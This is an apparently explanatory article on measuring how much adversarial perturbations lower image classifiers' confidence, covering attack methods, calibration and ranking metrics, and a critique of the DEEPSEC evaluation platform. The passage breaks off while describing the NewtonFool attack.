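# Measuring how far adversarial perturbations lower a classifier's confidence

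## Confidence scores and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. It also outputs a number between 0 and 1, its confidence in that label. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the image, no larger than a stated limit, that is optimised to mislead the classifier. Spammers were evading simple filters in a similar way by 2004. The first examples for deep neural networks date from December 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) showed that networks mislabelled photographs altered so slightly that a viewer could hardly tell.

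Adversarial examples are still usually defined by the wrong label they produce. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for instance, describes a small, well-crafted change that makes the model give the wrong output. But a perturbation can also do harm by lowering the confidence while leaving the label correct, because many real systems act on the confidence. Measuring how far it falls is fiddly, and the first difficulty is deciding which number to read.

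### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers, negative ones included. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. If there are K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Every p_k is positive and together they sum to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the largest one, which is also the class with the largest logit. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, take that largest probability as the confidence. (Whether a confidence of 0.8 goes with being right 80% of the time is a separate matter, calibration, and they found that the networks of their day often failed at it.)

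The true-class probability is the probability of the correct label, whether or not the classifier predicts it. To read it off, one has to know the correct label. While the prediction is right the two numbers are identical, which is probably why people use the words loosely. They separate once the label flips. Take an invented classifier with three classes and a picture of a cat:

| Image | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Probabilities | Prediction | Confidence | True-class probability |
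|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | cat | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Mild attack | 2.5, 2.3, 1 | 0.49, 0.40, 0.11 | cat | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Stronger attack | 2, 3, 1 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | dog | 0.67 | 0.24 |

From the second row to the third, the attack gets stronger and the confidence rises, while the true-class probability keeps falling. With K classes, the confidence, which is the largest class probability, cannot be lower than 1/K, but the true-class probability can be arbitrarily close to zero.

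Real attacks often produce the result in the third row. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attacked a small network that classifies handwritten digits in an early experiment, described in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong labels. The correct labels for those digits therefore had an average probability of at most 2.4%, but someone logging only the confidence would have noticed very little.

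One more property of the softmax matters for attacks. Only the differences between logits count, since adding 5 to all of them leaves every probability where it was. So an attacker can lower the confidence by pushing the winning logit down or by pushing a rival up, and most attacks do some of both. (Dividing all the logits by one constant, the temperature, also changes the confidence, with no attack at all.)

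### Scores on boxes

An object detector has to locate objects as well as classify them, so it attaches a score to every box it predicts. *You Only Look Once* (2015) introduced the first of the YOLO detectors, which divides the image into a grid and predicts several boxes for each cell. Each box has two numbers for position, two for size and one for confidence. The paper defines confidence as the probability that the box contains an object multiplied by the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. The network also estimates the probability of each class, given that there is an object. Multiplying this probability by the box's confidence gives a score for each class on each box.

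The overlap in that product is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. With an offset of 50 pixels, the IoU is 0.33. During training, the network can compare its box with one that a person has drawn. In use there is no such box, so the network has to estimate the overlap along with its other outputs.

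Evaluators also use IoU to decide whether a predicted box matches a real object. They set a minimum, such as 0.5, and count any box below it as a miss. An attack can therefore make an object disappear from the results either by lowering the box's confidence score or by moving the box off the object while leaving its confidence unchanged.

IoU has a third use, which resembles the second but doesn't involve the ground truth. Detectors tend to propose many boxes for the same object, and a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression thins them out. In *AdROD* (2026), a study of detectors for self-driving cars, this step first discards every box that scores below 0.3, so a box at 0.29 never reaches the car's other systems. It then removes any remaining box that overlaps a more prominent one with an IoU above 0.4.

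### What happens when the score is low

A classifier always returns some label, even when its confidence is low, so the effect of low confidence depends on the system around it. Guo and colleagues give two examples. If a car's detection network cannot confidently predict whether there is an obstruction ahead, the car should rely more on its other sensors for braking. If a network for diagnosing disease has low confidence, control should pass to a doctor. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, describe the general pattern, in which users pick a confidence threshold, accept the predictions above it, and handle the rest differently, for example by asking an expert or declining to answer.

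When a system refers low-confidence cases to a doctor or declines to answer them, an attacker can disrupt it by lowering its confidence in correct answers, without making the classifier wrong. The doctor may then have to review cases the classifier had already solved, but a person still looks at them. In a detector, a low score means the rest of the system treats the object as absent, so nobody checks. A drop of 0.3 that would only waste an expert's time in the first system can therefore hide a pedestrian in a detector.

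An attack's measured success rate also depends on the confidence threshold. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the attack success rate against one detector, YOLO11s, from 67.2% to 83.8%.

Attackers target the discarding step. *AdROD* describes the usual method for hiding an object with an adversarial patch, a visible pattern that the attacker prints and sticks on the object. The attacker minimises a weighted sum of two terms, one for the detector's confidence in the object and one that penalises colours that are implausible or hard to print. A patch can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes within a limited area, whereas a perturbation over a whole image can change every pixel but only slightly.

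### How large a perturbation is

The image is a list x of pixel values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). The perturbation is a list δ of the same length, and the altered image is x + δ. Limiting δ requires a single number for its size, and researchers mostly use one of two measures.

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm allowed.

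Galil and El-Yaniv test an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.005. Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255, so this budget allows a change of about 1.3 levels (0.005 × 255). A value of 120 may move to anywhere between 118.7 and 121.3, and saving the result as an ordinary image file limits it to 119, 120 or 121. Nobody would see a change this small, but the attack may change every value at once, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values.

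The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms permit different perturbations. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) uses both on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs, with ε = 8/255 for ℓ∞ and ε = 0.5 for ℓ2. The ℓ∞ limit lets each of an image's 3,072 values change by up to eight grey levels. The ℓ2 limit allows only 2.3 levels per value if the change is spread evenly, but it also lets the attacker change a single value by 127 levels. An ε is therefore meaningless without its norm and scale. The choice of ε also depends on the data. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses ℓ∞ limits of 0.1 and 0.2 on small greyscale images of clothing, which allow changes of 25 and 51 grey levels that would be obvious in a photograph.

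Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest ℓ2 change to the input that would produce it. Most later work instead sets a maximum size for the change and measures how much damage a change within that limit can do.

### Three ways to find one

The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the loss L, the quantity that training tries to make small. For a classifier this is normally the negative logarithm of the true-class probability, so raising the loss and lowering that probability are the same thing. The attacker then computes the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction that raises the loss, and moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

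$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

The method clips values outside the valid range back into it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the method as reducing "classification confidence". This is accurate until the predicted label changes, after which it holds only for the probability of the true class.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why changes of one grey level can affect a classifier's score. In this model, the score is a weighted sum of the n inputs. If the weights have average size m, then moving each input by ε in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by εmn. With ε = 0.005, n = 150,528 and an invented average weight of 0.01, the reduction is about 7.5. If the score is a logit, a drop of 7.5 cuts the odds of its class against any other by a factor of more than 1,800. Random changes of the same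 size mostly cancel in the sum, which is why optimising the perturbation matters. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply.

Close enough is still not exact, and the gradient at the original image can mislead a few grey levels away. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard choice, therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

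$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π is projection, which moves the result back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the allowed region around the original image. Durgule's settings are typical. He starts from a random point in the region and takes 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, which is enough to cross the region and turn around. For the final measurement he runs the attack from three random starts and keeps the worst result for each image. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starts on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist.

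*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) perturbs an image without using the model's gradient. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each colour channel shifted up or down by ε at random. It then picks a square at a random place, shifts its colours up or down by ε, and queries the model. If the margin between the score of the correct class and that of the highest-scoring other class has shrunk, it keeps the square; otherwise it discards it. It repeats this step up to 10,000 times, making the squares smaller on a fixed schedule. The search stops as soon as the predicted label changes, so someone who wants the lowest possible confidence without changing the label would have to rewrite the stopping rule.

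### What the attacker can see

The two gradient methods are white-box attacks, which means they need access to the model's parameters and gradients. Black-box attacks work without that access, but they differ in what the attacker can see. In Square Attack, the attacker sees the score of every class for each query, while decision-based attacks get only the predicted label. Galil and El-Yaniv also limit their black-box attacker to the label, so they compute the perturbation on ten networks of their own and then apply it to the target.

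That last step relies on transfer, the effect on one model of a perturbation computed on another. Szegedy and colleagues noticed transfer in 2013 and found that it can be uneven. They built adversarial digits that a network with two hidden layers of 100 units always misclassified. A similar network with layers of 200 units misclassified only 6.6% of them. When the digits were built for the larger network instead, the smaller one misclassified 20.3%.

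Transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks, since a white-box attacker can do anything that a black-box attacker can. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks in 2017 kept an accuracy of 46% against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against black-box and transfer attacks. If transfer attacks are stronger, the likely cause is gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attack although the model is no more robust. Habibi and colleagues run projected gradient descent, Square Attack and transfer from a separate network side by side partly to detect gradient masking.

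## Measures of a fall in confidence

Suppose the classifier from the cat example gives a new picture of a cat the logits 4 (cat), 2 (dog) and 0 (fox), and an attack changes them to 3, 2.5 and 0. The label is still "cat", but the confidence has fallen from 0.867 to 0.604. There are several reasonable ways to express that fall as one number, and they sometimes rank two attacks differently by damage.

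### One image

If a class has probability p before the attack and p′ after it, the absolute drop is p − p′ (here 0.26) and the relative drop is (p − p′)/p (here 30%).

The change in log-odds starts from the odds of the class, which are its probability divided by the probability of all the other classes together. The attack lowers the odds of "cat" from 6.5 to 1.5. The measure is the fall in their natural logarithm, which comes to 1.45:

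$$\Delta_{\text{log-odds}} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

The logit margin leaves the softmax out altogether. It is the logit of a class c minus the highest logit among its rivals:

$$m_c = z_c - \max_{j \neq c} z_j$$

The margin falls by 1.5, from 2 to 0.5. It equals the log-odds when there are only two classes, but with more classes the log-odds also depend on those scoring below the runner-up (here, the fox), so the two measures differ a little.

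The absolute drop in probability is the natural measure for a system with a confidence threshold, because the system acts on the probability itself. Near 0 or 1, however, the absolute drop is a poor measure of what changed inside the network. A fall from 0.999 to 0.990 and a fall from 0.600 to 0.591 are both absolute drops of 0.009. The first lowers the odds from 999 to 99, a fall of 2.3 in log-odds, while the second lowers them from 1.50 to 1.44, a fall of 0.04.

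The evaluator must also choose which class to follow. Suppose a stronger attack on the same picture produces the logits 2, 5 and 0. The label flips to "dog" with a confidence of 0.947, and the true-class probability is 0.047. In the table, a minus sign marks a rise.

| Measure | Mild attack, either probability | Strong attack, confidence | Strong attack, true-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
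| Absolute drop | 0.26 | −0.08 | 0.82 |
| Relative drop | 30% | −9% | 95% |
| Fall in log-odds | 1.45 | −1.00 | 4.88 |
| Fall in logit margin | 1.5 | −1.0 | 5.0 |

The strong attack appears harmless under every formula in the middle column. Anyone reporting confidence should therefore either include only images whose predicted label the attack did not change or report the true-class probability as well.

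Images that the classifier gets wrong before the attack also need to be measured separately. Lower confidence in a wrong answer is an improvement, at least for a system that refers doubtful cases to a person. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack therefore lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in incorrect ones, so the average over both groups could stay the same even if the attack succeeded.

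### The same change at another temperature

Multiplying or dividing every logit in the mild attack by 5 doesn't change the predicted label. The same is true for any other picture, so a perturbation that flips the label at one scale also flips it at the others.

| Logits before and after | Confidence before and after | Absolute drop | Fall in log-odds | Fall in margin | Fall in margin, as a share |
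|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 10, 0), (15, 12.5, 0) | 0.99995, 0.924 | 0.08 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 75% |
| (4, 2, 0), (3, 2.5, 0) | 0.867, 0.604 | 0.26 | 1.45 | 1.5 | 75% |
| (0.8, 0.4, 0), (0.6, 0.5, 0) | 0.472, 0.408 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.3 | 75% |

The absolute drop is 0.08, 0.26 or 0.06. It is largest in the middle row because large logits push both probabilities close to 1 and small ones push both close to 1/3. A reader therefore can't correct for the temperature with a simple rule such as "overconfident models show small drops". The falls in log-odds and margin do change in one direction from row to row, but the margin's fall differs by a factor of 25 between the top row and the bottom one.

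Only the last column holds still. Multiplying all logits by a constant multiplies both margins by that constant, and it cancels when one divides. (The ratio has a weakness of its own, which is that an image with a starting margin near zero can produce an enormous percentage from a trivial change.)

An average drop in confidence of 0.26 for one model and 0.06 for another is not, by itself, evidence that the first model is more fragile, because a difference in softmax temperature could account for the whole gap. Comparing two attacks on the same model avoids this problem, since the temperature is the same for both.

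One remedy is to calibrate each model before attacking it. Temperature scaling does this by fitting one number, the temperature, on held-out labelled images and dividing all logits by it, which leaves the network unchanged. Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective on most of their datasets in 2017. For the three classifiers in the table, the fitted temperatures differ by exactly the same factors as the logits, so after scaling all three have the same logits and show the same drop.

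Calibration solves only part of the problem for real models, which differ by more than a constant factor. It constrains averages over many images, not the confidence on any single image. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.8 for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot fall. Another model with the same accuracy might report 0.99 on easy images and 0.5 on hard ones and be just as well calibrated, yet its confidence on the easy images could fall much further. Calibration can also be worse than it appears. A literature review in *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2019 evaluation that found temperature scaling, and the older two-parameter method it simplifies, to be less well calibrated than earlier work had reported.

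Guo and colleagues assume that the images used to fit the calibration and those used to test it come from the same distribution, but attacked images come from a different one. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tried a range of recalibration methods against attacks on confidence and still found significant limitations. This is less of a problem for someone who only wants to compare two models, because the mismatch after the attack is part of what they are trying to measure. Refitting the temperature on attacked images is ruled out for the same reason, since it would cancel some of the fall in confidence.

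A fair comparison would fit each model's temperature on the same clean images, freeze it, and report the absolute drop together with the proportional fall in the margin. If the two measures rank the models differently, the ranking depends on the choice of scale and nobody should lean on it. (An extreme temperature can also cause gradient masking.)

### Many images

Most studies report the average drop in confidence over a test set, but very different results can have the same average. For example, suppose a classifier labels 100 images correctly, each with a confidence of 0.95. One attack lowers every confidence to 0.90, while another lowers ten to 0.45 and leaves the rest unchanged. The mean drop is 0.05 in both cases. If the system discards answers with a confidence below 0.8, the first attack has no effect on which answers it keeps, but the second makes it discard ten correct ones.

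Quantiles distinguish the two cases. The median drop and the 95th percentile are both 0.05 in the first case, while in the second the median is 0 and the 95th percentile is 0.5. Reporting the full distribution is better still, for instance as a curve showing the share of images whose confidence fell by at least a given amount. High percentiles need a reasonably large sample, because with 100 images the 99th percentile depends on only one or two of them.

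The distribution has to be of the drop in confidence for each image. Comparing histograms of confidence from before and after the attack isn't enough, because they would be identical if one image went from 0.9 to 0.5 and another from 0.5 to 0.9.

### Calibration error

A different kind of summary compares confidence with accuracy. Guo and colleagues sort the predictions by confidence into M bins of equal width. For each bin B_m they compute the accuracy, acc(B_m), which is the share of its predictions that are correct, and the average confidence, conf(B_m). A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, bin by bin. A calibrated model follows the diagonal, an overconfident model runs below it and an underconfident one above it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the n predictions:

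$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

ECE measures how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, not how far the confidence has fallen. Confidence can fall while ECE stays the same, or hold steady while ECE changes. In the following invented example, a classifier reports one level of confidence for 60 of its 100 test images and a lower level for the other 40, so two bins are enough to compute ECE.

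| | 60 images: confidence, number correct | 40 images: confidence, number correct | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.95, 56 | 0.80, 33 | 0.89 | 89% | 0.02 |
| Attack that also flips labels | 0.65, 38 | 0.45, 19 | 0.57 | 57% | 0.02 |
| Attack that leaves labels alone | 0.65, 56 | 0.45, 33 | 0.57 | 89% | 0.32 |

Without an attack, the first bin has an accuracy of 0.933 and a gap of 0.017, and the second has an accuracy of 0.825 and a gap of 0.025. Weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, these gaps give an ECE of 0.02. The label-flipping attack lowers the mean confidence by 0.32 and the accuracy by 32 percentage points, but the ECE stays the same because the classifier's lower confidence correctly reflects its higher error rate. Someone who monitored only the ECE would therefore miss the attack.

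In the bottom row, the ECE of 0.32 is exactly the accuracy minus the mean confidence. When every bin errs in the same direction, the ECE always equals the gap between these two averages and so adds no information to them. Most bins will err in the same direction after an attack that only lowers confidence. The ECE becomes informative when some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, because it adds up gaps that would cancel in the averages.

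Obadinma and colleagues derive an upper bound on the ECE an attacker can cause without changing any predicted label. For a classifier with K classes and accuracy q, the ECE is highest when the attacker lowers the confidence of every correct prediction to about 1/K and raises that of every wrong one to 1. The correct predictions then contribute q(1 − 1/K) to the ECE and the wrong ones contribute 1 − q, so the upper bound is 1 − q/K. For 100 classes and an accuracy of 89%, the bound is 0.991. Lowering every confidence to 1/K would give an ECE of only 0.88.

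The absolute value in the formula removes the direction of the error, so a reader needs the reliability diagram or the mean confidence to know whether an attack made the model underconfident or overconfident. The diagram, however, doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for uses where the worst case matters. It is 0.375 in the bottom row of the table.

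All these figures depend on where the bin edges fall. Obadinma and colleagues therefore add the Kolmogorov–Smirnov error, which needs no bins. To compute it, they sort the predictions by confidence, keep running totals of confidence and of correct answers, and divide the largest gap between the two totals by n, the number of predictions. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) repeats its analysis with several variants of ECE, the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood to check that its findings don't depend on one metric.

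### Scoring the probabilities

Those last two scores need no bins either. Both compare the classifier's probabilities with the correct answer one image at a time and then take the average. If p_ik is the probability of class k for image i, and y_ik is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the Brier score is

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses only the probability of the correct class, written here as p_i:

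$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Lower values are better for both. Guo and colleagues leave out the division by n, and some authors count only one class in a two-class Brier score, which halves it. The example uses five images and two classes. The classifier gets the first four images right and the fifth wrong, and neither attack changes a label. The last row gives the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which measures ranking.

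| Image | Prediction | Confidence, no attack | Confidence, attack A | Confidence, attack B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 2 | right | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 3 | right | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 4 | right | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Mean confidence | | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Brier score | | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| NLL | | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
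| AURC | | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

With two classes, an image contributes 2(1 − p_i)² to the Brier score. Before the attack, image 1 contributes 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. Image 5, whose correct class has a probability of 0.40, contributes 0.72, more than the other four together. The same two images contribute 0.05 and 0.92 to the NLL.

The Brier score and the NLL both measure the overall quality of the predicted probabilities, but they differ in how much a single image can contribute. One image can add at most 2 to the Brier sum, while its contribution to the NLL has no limit. A true-class probability of 0.0001 contributes 9.2 to the NLL, as much as 32 images at 0.75. An attack that pushes the true-class probability close to zero on a few images will therefore raise the NLL sharply, so a large rise may come from only a handful of images. The per-image NLL is also the loss that the gradient attacks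 in the previous section are designed to increase, so a rise in NLL is the most direct sign that such an attack worked as intended.

Guo and colleagues cite a standard result that the NLL is lowest, on average, only when a model's probabilities match the true ones. The NLL is therefore a good overall score, but it is hard to interpret because a change may come from calibration, accuracy or both. In 2017, they trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the test error fell from 29% to 27%, but calibration worsened and the NLL on the same images rose. According to the review in *VOLTA*, work from 2021 found that newer designs such as vision transformers combined high accuracy with good calibration.

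### Ranking and the risk–coverage curve

Attack A in the table does more damage than attack B by mean confidence, Brier score and NLL. But attack B may do more damage to a system that answers when it is confident and otherwise asks a doctor, because it pushes the confidence of one correct prediction below that of the wrong one. Attack A lowers all the confidences but keeps them in order, with the wrong prediction still at the bottom.

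The risk–coverage curve measures this ordering. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. With c_i for the confidence in image i and τ for the threshold,

$$R(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of errors with } c_i \ge \tau}{\text{number of predictions with } c_i \ge \tau}$$

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives the general form, in which any loss can replace a plain count of errors. Lowering the threshold step by step and plotting risk against coverage produces the curve. Galil and El-Yaniv show one for ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with no attack. The network's error rate is about 5% on all images and about 0.5% on the 80% where it is most confident.

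The area under this curve is the average selective risk over all coverages. In the five-image example, accepting the one, two, three, four and five most confident predictions gives risks of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1/5, with a mean of 0.04. After attack B, the risks are 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 1/5, with a mean of 0.09. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area as the expected risk when the target coverage is picked at random.

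Two reference values help in judging an AURC. As *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out, rejecting predictions in random order gives the overall error rate at every coverage, which is 0.20 here. Ranking the wrong prediction first gives 0.46, the worst possible value at this accuracy. Because the scale depends on accuracy, an attack that flips labels will raise the AURC even if the ranking stays as good. Galil and El-Yaniv avoid this by holding accuracy fixed when comparing AURC, Brier score and NLL before and after their attack.

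The AURC depends on the confidences only through their order. Dividing all scores by 2 would not change it, which is an advantage when the scores aren't meant as probabilities. But using it implicitly assumes that the operator can reset the threshold to get back the coverage they want. Suppose the threshold in the example is fixed at 0.7. The system accepts four out of five predictions without an attack and only two after attack A, although the AURC is 0.04 in both cases.

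In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), Traub, Bungert and colleagues raise a different objection, that the AURC gives too much weight to confident mistakes. In the example of the five images, moving the wrong prediction from last place to fourth adds 0.05 to the AURC, but moving it from second place to first adds 0.20, although each move swaps two neighbours. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives an error's weight in the AURC as −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions with lower confidence. The weight is 0.7 at the median and 4.6 at the 99th percentile.

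Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all predictions instead of only the accepted ones. Every swap in the example then adds the same 0.04. In their comparison of 13 ways to score confidence, this changed the rankings on five of six datasets. Whether the AURC's heavier weight on high-confidence errors is a flaw depends on the use. If a system acts only on its most confident predictions, an attack that puts one mistake among them should count heavily. But an attack that lowers confidence in correct answers does much of its damage further down the ranking, where the AURC is less sensitive.

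### DEEPSEC and its averages

Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) tried to standardise such measurements with *DEEPSEC*, a software platform that brought together many attacks, defences and measures. They ran these mainly on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Two of the measures concern confidence. The average confidence of the adversarial class is the mean probability the model gives to the wrong label it now predicts. The average confidence of the true class is the mean probability it still gives to the correct label. An attacker wants the first to be high and the second low.

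In this section's terms, these are the average confidence and the average true-class probability after the attack. Reporting both avoids the confusion over flipped labels. Neither measures a fall, because neither subtracts the starting value. Both are also averaged only over the images on which the attack succeeded, so they are undefined for an attack that lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.40 on 1,000 images without flipping a label.

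Counting only successes can also make a stronger attack look weaker. Suppose one attack flips ten easy images with a confidence of 0.95 in the wrong label. A second attack flips the same ten with the same confidence, plus 30 harder ones with a confidence of 0.70. The second attack's average is 0.76, so it scores lower on this measure even though it flips more images.

Carlini (2019) soon criticized the platform severely in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*. He doesn't discuss the two confidence measures by name, but several of his points apply to them. The most serious is that the platform computed its perturbations on undefended models and then applied them to the defended ones. The results therefore measure how well the perturbations transfer between models, but the DEEPSEC paper presents them as white-box evaluations.

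Carlini also objects to averaging over attacks, because an attacker will use whichever works best. The same objection applies to averaging confidence. If one attack lowers confidence to 0.2 on image 1 and leaves it at 0.9 on image 2, and another attack does the reverse, each has an average confidence of 0.55, but an attacker who can try both gets 0.2 on both images. A defence's score should take the lowest confidence that any attack reached on each image, then average these values over the images. DEEPSEC averaged even over attacks with different norms, which he calls uninformative.

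Some of the platform's published numbers were wrong. Its version of the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 30.4% of MNIST digits at ε = 0.3, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. When he ran the platform's code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so many of the differences between attacks, which the paper reported without error bars, could be noise. In one of its results, an attack did worse with a perturbation budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, which should never happen because the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does.

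DEEPSEC also used inconsistent denominators for its success rates. Against one defended model, it reported a success rate of 39% for a one-step attack and 16.3% for the much stronger iterative version. It had tested only the images that already fooled the undefended model, which were 134 out of 1,000 for the one-step attack and all 1,000 for the iterative one. The one-step attack therefore succeeded on about 52 images and the iterative one on 163.

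One of the developers had already answered the main criticism in a discussion on the project's code page. Carlini opened the discussion on 26 February 2019 under the title *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*. The developer replied that the paper limits its scope early on to attackers who know the model but not that a defence might be in place. The developer added that an attack tailored to each defence depends heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given one is the best. Carlini answered on 16 March that the paper should then say "transfer-only" wherever it draws a conclusion, and reported that a conference speaker had already cited it as evidence that defences withstand white-box attacks.

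The developer is right that no one can prove that an attack is the best. But a weak attack can only make a defence look better than it is, and replaying old perturbations is about as weak as an attack gets. The reply predates the written critique, which Carlini presented as a poster at the conference where DEEPSEC appeared, and doesn't address the faulty implementations or the missing error bars. The developers don't seem to have published a further response. On their project page, they mention only restructuring the code for readability, and the *DEEPSEC* entry in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, dates the last change to 21 May 2019, the same month as the critique.

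## Attacks designed to lower confidence without changing the label

Most attacks are designed to produce a wrong label and stop once they do. At that point the old and new labels have the same probability, so neither can be above 0.5. If the true-class probability falls from 0.95 to 0.49 under such an attack, the 0.49 mainly reflects where the attack stopped. A much more robust model would reach about the same probability after a larger perturbation. To measure how far confidence can fall within a fixed perturbation budget, an evaluator needs an attack designed to lower confidence directly.

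### The Carlini–Wagner confidence parameter

One of the best-known attacks has a setting named "confidence", which is easy to mistake for such an objective. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, pick a wrong label t in advance and look for the smallest change to the image that makes the network predict it. They minimise the size of the change plus a constant times

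$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where Z_i is the logit of class i. The value of f falls as t catches up with its closest rival and overtakes it. Once t leads by κ, f stays flat, and pushing further gains nothing. So κ is the lead, measured in logits, that the attack seeks for the wrong label. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attacks, lists the parameter as "confidence" and defines it in the same way, as the margin between logits needed to succeed. It is neither a probability nor a fall in one.

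κ largely determines the true-class probability after the attack. If the target class t has a logit at least κ above every other class, the correct class can have a probability of at most 1/(1 + e^κ), which is 0.5 for κ = 0 and 0.0067 for κ = 5. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 in their attacks. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) says that images altered with this default generally lie close to the decision boundary. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* adds that a slight further change may undo the misclassification.

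κ is measured in logits, so its meaning also depends on the temperature. A lead of 5 is much more significant in a network whose logits span 3 than in one whose logits span 50. Higher values of κ also don't reliably raise the probability of the wrong label. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), the average confidence in the wrong label peaked at a κ of about 1,000.

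Whether a defence appears to work can depend on κ. In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), a white-box version of the attack with κ = 0 evaded a detector based on the density of the data around an image, but did not evade a check on confidence. With κ = 5, the density detector caught every altered image on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner's attack measures the distance needed to reach a fixed margin, whereas a study of falling confidence has to measure the confidence at a fixed distance. One of their side experiments is still useful for such a study. They moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 original images per dataset to its adversarial version and found that the target's logit changed almost linearly. The softmax turns a linear change in logits into an S-shaped change in probability, so most of the fall in confidence happens near the boundary. In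 a two-class model whose logit margin shrinks steadily from 8 to 0, the confidence is 0.9997 at the start, 0.982 halfway, 0.881 after three quarters of the distance and 0.5 at the end. An attacker with half the budget needed to flip the label would lower the confidence by less than 0.02.

### NewtonFool

Jang, Wu and Jha (2017), in *Objective Metrics and Gradient Descent Algorithms for Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, attack the predicted class directly. Their method, NewtonFool, assumes that close to almost any image there is another for which the network gives the same class a probability near zero. If p is the current probability of the class, g its gradient with respect to the pixels, x₀ the original image and K the number of classes, each step adds

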